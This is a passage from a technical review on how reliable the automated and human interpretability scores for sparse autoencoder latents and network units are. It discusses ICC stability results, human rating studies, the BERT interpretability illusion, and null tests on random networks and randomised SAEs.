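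Redundancy does not lower the scores, because the judge considers each unit separately, so ten near-copies of a readable unit would all score highly. The inactive texts also make high scores easier to get. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random inactive text seldom resembles an active one. A unit that responds only to river banks could score well with the explanation "the word *bank*", since hardly any of the random texts would mention a financial bank. Paulo and colleagues suggest using texts that activate similar latents as harder tests, and cite earlier work in which many explanations could not distinguish a latent from its close neighbours.

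For the same reason, a unit can score well even if it is inactive on much of the text its explanation describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested latents on newly generated texts that were meant to activate them. Eight latents with autointerp scores above 0.9 were active on none of these texts, though the way the texts began may explain this for three of them. Other scores seemed too low. In a random sample of latents that had autointerp scores of 0.6 or less but were active on at least 80% of their new texts, most looked interpretable on reading.

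### Whether a unit gets the same score twice

Karvonen and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell SAE designs apart with autointerp. Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether scores depend more on the details of the scoring procedure than on the SAE design. They studied SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. In each experiment, they aimed to score about 250 latents on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

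They varied four choices in the procedure, one at a time. They took texts from the Pile (the SAEs' training data), the web collection C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. Within the Pile, they made five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that most strongly activated each latent. They used two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and reworded each explanation three times. The judge was always Gemini Flash. For comparison, they also scored three SAE designs with everything else fixed.

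Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Variance between latents reflects lasting differences in their scores, and variance within latents reflects how much a latent's score changes with the procedure. If every latent kept the same score across procedures, the ICC would be 1. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values of 0.75 or more as good and values below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same latent agree no better than scores for different latents. In each cell below, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

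| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording the explanation barely changes simulation or detection scores, which suggests that the judge responds to the meaning. However, every score depends heavily on which texts are used. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a latent for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia than on code. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

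The random draw is harder to justify, because nobody who reports a score intends it to depend on which ten examples were drawn. For one Pythia-160M latent, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation scores still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so checking that the explanations agree would not have revealed the problem. Its detection score was 0.65 every time.

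Van der Ben and colleagues then estimated how much of the variance in scores comes from each source. For simulation on Pythia-160M, their main text attributes 59% to the random draw and less than 7% to the SAE design. The table in their appendix, which has the full results, gives 50% and 2%:

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
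| Pythia-160M, detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Pythia-160M, fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Apertus-8B, simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Apertus-8B, detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| Apertus-8B, fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| Apertus-8B, purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

In both sets of figures, the four procedural choices together outweigh the design for every score on both models. Each row adds up to about 100%, so the percentages show only the relative sizes of these five sources and exclude the differences between latents. They also depend on what van der Ben and colleagues chose to compare. Three SAE designs of the same general kind may differ little, while Wikipedia and computer code differ a lot. The result does not imply that autointerp misses large differences, such as the one Paulo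 and colleagues found between SAE latents and neurons.

Where the SAE design did matter, the best design depended on the score. On Apertus-8B, BatchTopK averaged 0.70 on detection, against 0.62 for each of the other two designs. On simulation it came last, with 0.51 against 0.68 and 0.64.

### How far to trust the reliability results

The effect of the random draw looks partly systematic. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, although each average covers more than 200 latents. If the ten texts for each latent were an independent random sample, the averages should differ by only a few hundredths. On Apertus-8B, the five draws rank in the same order by average score, and the averages are about as far apart. Something seems to have raised or lowered most latents' scores together, which could happen if a draw used texts of the same rank for every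 latent. The ICC for draws counts such a shift as unreliability, but it would largely cancel out in a comparison of two methods on the same draw.

A shift shared by all latents could not change their order, however, and the order was unstable too. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the sets of *k* top-scoring latents, *T<sub>A</sub>* and *T<sub>B</sub>*, under two conditions:

$$J_k = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A \cup T_B|}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J_k}{k/(2N-k)}$$

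*J<sub>k</sub>* is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. The lift divides *J<sub>k</sub>* by the value expected if both sets were chosen at random from *N* latents, so a lift of 1 is chance. After rewording, the lift for the top ten on detection was about 43 on both models, so about nine of the ten latents stayed the same. Between random draws, the lift for simulation was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.97 on Apertus-8B, so two top-ten lists shared less than one latent on average. Someone who picks the ten best-scoring latents to study or to use for steering a model may be picking them by luck.

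Some of the instability probably comes from how small the tests were. Detection used ten active and ten inactive texts, so scores could change only in steps of 0.05. If a judge answers correctly with probability 0.7, a score from 20 texts has a standard error of about 0.10, compared with about 0.03 for the 200 texts that Paulo and colleagues used. Fuzzing averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, hardly above chance, whereas the median for Paulo and colleagues was about 0.76. When nearly all latents score close to chance, the differences between them are too small to measure reliably. In the simulation test, the judge gave one number per text, although simulation normally requires a prediction for every token. Simulation of individual tokens could be more stable or less.

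The study did not vary the judge. *C²R* (2026), which tests a change to SAE training, replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. Weaker judges can do much worse. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time. Its scores correlated with those of four larger models at 0.58 to 0.65, while the larger models' scores correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91.

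### Small differences between methods

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with reconstruction errors weighted more heavily in some dimensions than in others. On Pythia-160M, the average autointerp score rose by 3.8 percentage points. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, on the same model, average detection scores changed by 3.3 points from one corpus to another with no change to the SAE. A gap of this size between scores from two papers is therefore poor evidence that one method is better.

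Cui and colleagues' result is stronger than such a comparison because they scored both kinds of SAE themselves and found gains of 0.8 to 6.9 points at all 12 layers. But it would be much more convincing if the gains held up over several random draws and more than one corpus.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check that researchers can run before they interpret a difference. It repeats the scoring several times while varying one choice, by default the random draw. An ICC below 0.5, or a lift below 2 for the top-ranked latents, is a warning that the scores are too unstable for the comparison. They also ask every paper to report:

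- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus;
- the number of active examples and how the researchers selected them;
- the number of independent draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one;
- the explainer's name and version;
- at least one measure of stability.

The list does not mention the judge, although the results with weaker judges suggest that papers should name it too.

Van der Ben and colleagues tested the scores' reliability (whether they are consistent) but not their validity (whether they measure how well anyone understands the units). Scores could pass this test without being valid. For example, the number of letters in an explanation would be the same every time someone counted it, but it would be useless as a measure of understanding.

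## What human raters have found

An automated interpretability score matters only if it reflects what people can understand. For this reason, Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the gold standard and consider a language-model judge valid only to the extent that it agrees with people. Human ratings could also show directly whether more faithful decompositions are harder to understand, but so far they have not. None of the studies below set out to vary faithfulness while people rated the units, and none reports how the ratings changed with it. The closest evidence comes from three 2024 comparisons in which people rated units from methods that differed somewhat in accuracy.

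### Blind ratings of SAEs and transcoders

The penalty that keeps an ordinary SAE sparse also makes it underestimate how strongly its latents are active. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this by using one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to set their strengths, and penalizing only the first. At many of the sites they tested, the Gated SAE needed half as many active latents as an ordinary SAE to reach the same loss recovered.

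Five raters then judged 150 latents from SAEs for the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from SAEs for Gemma-7B. The raters saw the latents in random order and did not know which design had produced them. They answered yes, maybe or no to whether some explanation fitted each latent, especially on the examples that activated it most. The researchers scored these answers 2, 1 and 0, and compared latents with the same rater, model and position in the model. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (one-sided *p* = 0.06).

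So the more accurate design was no harder to read, and may have been slightly easier. But a better design can reconstruct more accurately with the same number of active latents, or equally accurately with fewer, and these two improvements could affect readability differently. The analysis did not relate the ratings to reconstruction accuracy or to the number of active latents.

A few months later, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) tested JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent is active only above a learned threshold. At a given L0, these raised the prediction loss of Gemma 2 9B no more than two rival designs did, and often less. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, again without knowing the design. They saw examples from the latent's whole range of activity and said whether it mostly had one meaning. The three designs received similar ratings. The researchers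 call JumpReLU a mild improvement, so the result is weak evidence of how a large gain in accuracy would affect readability.

The researchers could have learned more from the same data by comparing ratings across different numbers of active latents. For each design, they chose SAEs with about 20, 75 and 150 active latents, and SAEs with more active latents normally reconstruct more accurately. But they pooled the three levels and reported the ratings by design. Each level has 135 ratings, enough to detect a difference of roughly 12 percentage points. The comparison still couldn't show whether a difference came from the accuracy or from the number of active latents.

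Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 latents from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE, both for one layer of Pythia-410M. They rated the latents themselves, looking only at each latent's top examples, and learned which method each came from after they had judged them all.

| Verdict | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

With so few latents, the 6-point gap in the top row has a 95% interval of about −10 to 22 points. A clearer difference is that 16 of the SAE's interpretable latents, but only six of the transcoder's, seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. Such latents are easy to interpret but may reveal little about what the model does with the text, and the rating "interpretable" does not distinguish them from the others.

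In a separate test, transcoders damaged the model's predictions no more than SAEs with the same sparsity. The SAEs in that test reconstructed the MLP layer's output, while the SAE in the blind comparison reconstructed the layer's input, so transcoders were compared with different kinds of SAE for accuracy and for readability.

### Larger studies of vision networks

The largest human studies tested whether more capable image-processing networks have more readable units, not whether more faithful decompositions do. They are still useful here because they exposed problems in the rating tasks.

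Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, recruited more than 1,900 people to judge 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 people per unit. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. People were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, where guessing would give 50%. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and classified images with about 60% to 85% accuracy, but none had more readable units than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. All the units were neurons or channels (groups of neurons that apply the same weights across the image), which are the network's own parts, so the study did not vary faithfulness.

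The 80% figure depended on extreme examples. The two new images were normally among those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply, and units that had been easy did not reliably stay easy.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another weakness. They repeated the task for two networks but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (95% interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%), apparently because the weakly activating images still helped them rule out the wrong answer. ResNet-50 scored higher on the original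 task, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 ranks higher when each score is compared with its baseline, at 27 points above compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants couldn't solve by ruling out a wrong answer, and applied them to SAE latents from six networks. In the first, participants click where they think a latent is active in a new image. A click scores 50 where activity is average for that image and 100 where it is strongest. In the second, participants describe the latent and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A description's plausibility is its similarity to the parts of images that activate the latent most, with chance at 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions. The results come from 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

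| Network | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The first two networks learned to classify labelled images, and the other four are newer, general-purpose models. On clicks, plausibility and agreement, all four scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. Colin and colleagues found no correlation between readability and performance on other tasks. With only six networks, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Each network also had its own SAE, so any differences in how well the SAEs reconstruct are mixed up with differences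 between the networks.

The last column shows that people were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on clicks and agreement. This is a reason for caution about the blind SAE ratings, because a rater who answers "yes, this latent is interpretable" is reporting something close to confidence, and nobody in the 2024 comparisons tested whether the raters' explanations were right.

Colin and colleagues also found that networks whose latents are active in small, compact parts of the image were easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable relationship of a similar kind among individual units. The clicking task may favour compact latents because they give raters an obvious place to click, but the descriptions showed the same relationship.

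Ratings also depend on how researchers illustrate a unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared three methods of generating images to illustrate the same 100 SAE latents. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly the images in each set shared a meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4, without being told which method had made each set. The people and both models gave the same method the highest scores. Since the latents were the same for all three methods, a low rating can result from the illustrations rather than the latent.

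### How well machine judges agree with people

Human studies are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, built a program to take the participants' place in the task with two new images. It gives the probability of choosing correctly as

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

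Here *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ are the new images that activate the unit strongly and weakly, *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ are the two sets of example images, and *s* measures how similar an image is to a set. The function *σ* turns the total into a probability, and *α* is a constant the researchers fitted to 5% of the units with human scores. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 tasks.

The program's scores correlated with the 2023 human results at 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for single units. Even a perfect program would have reached only about 0.82 for single units, because about 30 answers per unit leave noise in the human scores. The researchers then picked the 42 units the program scored highest and the 42 it scored lowest in each of two networks. When 236 new participants judged these units, the correlation was 0.85.

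The researchers used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less readable units, a trend that had not appeared for natural images in the human study of nine networks. But the program shares a flaw with the human task it imitates. Two of the four terms in its formula compare the new images with the weakly activating set, so it can be right by elimination, just as people can.

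For language models, Paulo and Belrose gave people and Claude Sonnet 3.5 the same intruder detection test on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. The researchers did the human trials themselves, usually 10 to 20 per latent. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest tenth of a latent's activity. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The table shows how the human and Claude scores correlate with other scores for the same latents.

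| Score | Human intruder detection | Claude intruder detection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude intruder detection | 0.84 | – |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Similarity of active examples | 0.48 | 0.51 |

(The last row comes from a small model that measures whether texts that activate a latent resemble one another.) The rank correlation between the human scores and Claude's was 0.85. On a smaller set of 40 latents, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. Claude usually scored latents lower than the people did, which suggests it was not relying on patterns too convoluted for a person to see.

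Detection, which is common and takes little compute, agrees with people much less well than intruder detection by Claude does. Across 56 latents, its correlation with people is 0.50, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.67, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 for Claude's intruder detection. Most of the gap seems to come from the task rather than the judge, because Claude's intruder scores correlate with detection at only 0.59. A judge's high correlation with people on one test therefore does not carry over to another test.

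*C²R* compared GPT-5-mini's predictions of when latents are active with human answers, and found a match rate of 97.3% and a correlation of 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, about 94% or 95% of those answers must have been the same, either all yes or all no. A judge that always gave that answer would then have matched people nearly as often as GPT-5-mini did, so the correlation is more informative than the match rate.

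In *From Input to Output* (2026), two experienced researchers independently rated how plausible an automated system's interpretations of 40 SAE latents were. They agreed on whether an interpretation passed in 92.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance, about 57%. Kappa was 0.826, where 1 is perfect agreement. The system's scores led to the same pass or fail verdict as one rater on 38 of the 40 latents, and as the other on 37. This is good evidence that the system can predict what experts find plausible, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

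### Why people can rate an unfaithful unit highly

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that people and machines can agree on what a unit means and both be wrong. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. For each of 25 randomly chosen positions in the list, which they call neurons, they collected the ten sentences with the highest values from one dataset. They did the same for 33 random directions in the space of these lists, and drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random draw.

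| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons. They did not measure the faithfulness of either, but they picked the random directions without regard to any role in the network. The result fits the automated scores from Cunningham and colleagues, which were almost no higher for SAE latents than for the baselines in a model's last layer.

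The patterns also changed with the dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 had its highest values on questions about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event, and in novels they were sentences about characters taking things out of pockets and bags. The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

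Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours with a common topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbours differ between datasets. A rater who sees only the top ten can't tell whether the direction represents the topic or the sentences at its far end just happen to share it. Dunefsky and colleagues' raters also saw only top examples. The raters for *Jumping Ahead* could judge this better because they also saw examples with weaker activity.

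The annotators imagined some of the patterns. They reported a pattern in about a third of their individual verdicts on random sets. They also differed greatly in how many they saw, from 0.56 patterns per set for one annotator to 1.6 for another. In the comparison of Gated and ordinary SAEs, only one rater judged each latent. Raters who see patterns everywhere will give both designs high ratings and hide a real difference between them, though this need not favour either design.

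Testing on several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, would have corrected the first description of neuron 221, but it would not expose a unit that misrepresents the network, such as Olah's transcoder latent for one repeated data point. More data would only confirm the raters' description of such a unit. In the rating tasks used for SAEs and transcoders in 2024, raters were never asked to compare a latent with the network's computation. The raters for *From Input to Output* saw a description of each latent's effect on the output, but they judged only whether the description was plausible.

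## High interpretability scores without learned features

People and language models can agree on what a unit means without checking it against the network. A null test, which repeats a measurement on something that lacks the property of interest, can show how much this matters. Researchers have run such tests on networks that have learned nothing and with SAEs that can't learn properly. If SAE latents score well because they capture what a network has learned, their scores should collapse in both cases.

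### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026, first released in 2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained model with three random ones. The "step 0" model is Pythia at the start of training, when its weights are still random. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. One of these kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), and the other had random embeddings too.

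All of these models embed a given token as the same vector every time it appears. A control removed even this regularity by using new random noise as the embedding each time, so the activations carried no reliable information about which words were in the text.

Heap and colleagues scored samples of 100 latents on detection and fuzzing, using versions of both scores where chance is 0.5. In many settings, latents from the trained and random models scored similarly, and the SAEs reconstructed the two models' activations about equally well. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave much the same result.

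The paper's appendix lists fuzzing scores for 16 randomly chosen latents from each version of the largest model, two from every fourth layer. The scores average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.84 for step 0, 0.87 for each of the other random models and 0.49 for the control. Fuzzing can therefore distinguish latents that respond to something consistent from those that don't, but it does not show whether the network was trained.

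On the billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues also tried an SAE with a dictionary only twice the size of the activation vector and four latents active at a time. Reconstruction became clearly worse, but autointerp scores stayed about the same. The scores did fall sharply in the deeper layers when they trained the SAE on only a million tokens.

### Why the latents of a random network are readable

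One possible explanation is that the sparsity comes from the text, where most features are absent at any point. Suppose that an activation vector *x* is a sum of a few feature directions plus some noise, and that a layer multiplies it by a random matrix *W*:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

Here *D* holds the feature directions, *z* is the sparse list of their strengths and *ε* is the noise. Multiplying by *W* changes the directions from *D* to *WD* but leaves *z* unchanged. An SAE that could recover the strengths before the layer may therefore be able to recover them after it, even though *W* is untrained.

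Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues ran a simulation in which they compressed 512 sparse features into 256 dimensions and passed the resulting vectors through a small random network. SAEs could reconstruct the input vectors with much sparser latents than they needed for Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, because these were fairly sparse regardless of the input. Word embeddings gave a similar result. A random network may therefore both preserve the sparsity of the text and create some of its own. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for both explanations but did not determine which matters more.

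Sparsity created by the network could help explain why SAEs reconstruct random models well. It probably doesn't explain why the latents are readable, because the control's activations also passed through a network, and the control's latents scored at chance. Readable latents seem to require consistent token representations.

Most of the readable latents in the random models respond to a single token or word fragment. One is active on the ampersand and has a perfect fuzzing score of 1.00, and another is active on the word *vegetables* and scores 0.96. After the first version of the study appeared, a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that such latents are the easiest to explain, because a language model can easily check whether a text contains a particular token.

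A latent can score highly without having a single meaning, because a short list of unrelated words is as easy to check as one word. The explainer described one random latent as responding to nouns including *core*, *literature*, *meals* and *fog*, and the latent scored 0.915.

### Trained latents depend less on single tokens

The same commenter expected SAEs on random models to lack some kinds of latent found in SAEs on trained models, such as latents that respond to a token's position in the text. Bricken and colleagues had already run a small version of the test in 2023, on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the SAE's latents responded to a single token, such as *span* or *nature*. The rest responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them sensibly. They concluded that training had given the trained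 model's activations a richer structure than the tokens alone would produce.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models of chess and Othello and checked the latents against the actual position on the board. SAEs from the trained models captured the position much better than SAEs from random models. Autointerp has no such check, so a latent can score well by following any consistent pattern.

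To measure the difference in ordinary language models, Heap and colleagues used token distribution entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. In its general form, entropy is

$$H \propto -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token *t*. It is zero if the latent is active on only one token and grows as the activity spreads. Heap and colleagues treat it as a preliminary measure of how abstract a latent is. The table gives averages for the latents in their appendix, with eight latents behind each number.

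| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Entropy rises steeply with depth in the trained model, while the latents in the random models depend on single tokens at every layer. This supports the commenters who expected trained networks to have richer latents, and Heap and colleagues agree that latents from trained models are more complex and abstract, especially in later layers. They claim only that average autointerp scores often don't reflect what SAEs learn from training.

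Evidence of abstraction needs both high entropy and a good explanation. The control's latents also have entropy, and a latent can be spread widely just because it is active on random tokens. Heap and colleagues found some latents in the trained model with both high entropy and a good explanation. One in layer 20, which responds to parts of surnames, has an entropy of 0.64 and a fuzzing score of 0.90. In the random models, latents that were active on a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse scores.

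The trained model's deeper latents also score slightly below the random models' latents, but each average covers only eight latents, so the gap of about 0.1 could be chance. Some of the gap comes from the explainer, which described one latent in layer 28 as responding to fragments of words even though all five examples for that latent mention Procter & Gamble. That latent scored 0.71. The random model's ampersand latent scored higher because its meaning was easier to identify.

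Another reason not to read the study as evidence that SAEs are unfaithful is that their latents may correctly describe a network that has learned nothing. A random network still turns the word *vegetables* into a particular pattern of activations, and a latent that is active on exactly that pattern describes it correctly. By the usual reconstruction tests, SAEs on random models are often about as faithful as SAEs on trained ones. A commenter in the forum thread was unsurprised by the result because they expected SAEs to learn the features of the data rather than those of the model.

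### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which sets the strengths of the latents, and a decoder, which holds their directions:

$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The function *f* sets most of the strengths to zero. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

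- The Frozen Decoder keeps every direction at its random starting value while the encoder learns.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder's weights random, so that training can change only the thresholds for activity and the directions.

If the standard scores reflect learned features, a fully trained SAE should beat all three easily. The main comparison used SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 active at a time, for layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Interpretability was measured by the detection score of 200 random latents. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new ones, with guessing scoring 0.5. Causal editing changes latents so that the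 model will, for example, say that Paris is in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Its score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second.

| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
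| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise the result as a match, with baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single baseline comes close on all three measures. The interpretability and editing scores come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and the probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder.

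The full results, which cover two SAE designs at three sites in two language models, also favour the trained SAEs more than the word "match" suggests. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even though each comparison had only three training runs per SAE, too few to detect small differences reliably. Small gaps also call for caution because Chanin's audit of SAEBench, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of the tests failed outright and the rest were noisier, and worse at telling SAEs apart, than researchers had assumed.

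A more basic limitation of the interpretability result is that a detection score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder decides. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, Korznikov and colleagues left the encoder free to learn and restricted the decoder, which the score doesn't depend on. When they froze the encoder instead, most latents scored below 0.7. The result therefore shows that latents can be readable even when training has barely been able to choose their directions, not that latents with random activity are usually readable. This still matters for faithfulness, because a latent's direction determines what it contributes to the reconstruction.

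How random the soft-frozen directions are is also debatable. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of any given feature lying within the permitted distance of one of the random starts. But a direction can move towards a feature without reaching it. A direction *d* at the limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where *r* is the random start and *u* is any perpendicular direction of length 1. Training can choose *u* to lie almost exactly along a feature, which gives *d* a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The baseline can therefore learn a good deal. A stricter limit of 0.95 still leaves room for a similarity of about 0.3. With that limit, causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, while explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

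Causal editing scores can also mislead, because an edit that changed nothing would preserve every other fact and could still score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one type of frozen SAE had an average explained variance of zero over three training runs and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it averaged 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. This near-tie mainly means that neither SAE was much use for editing. The result for layer 12 of Gemma is more informative because both the fully trained and the soft-frozen SAE scored well above 0.5.

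Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the baselines may do well on sparse probing because they have so many latents. Among tens of thousands, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test uses only the best one. When the classifier could use five latents, the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline at the same site grew from 0.03 to 0.05.

### A test with known features

Real networks don't come with a list of their true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions *f* in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each example:

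$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here *bᵢ* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and *cᵢ* is its strength. They then trained four SAE designs with the right number of latents and the right average number active. To find out whether an SAE had recovered a feature, they looked for the latent whose direction was most similar to it:

$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

When every feature was equally common, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. The other three had found different directions that reconstructed the activations fairly well.

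In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

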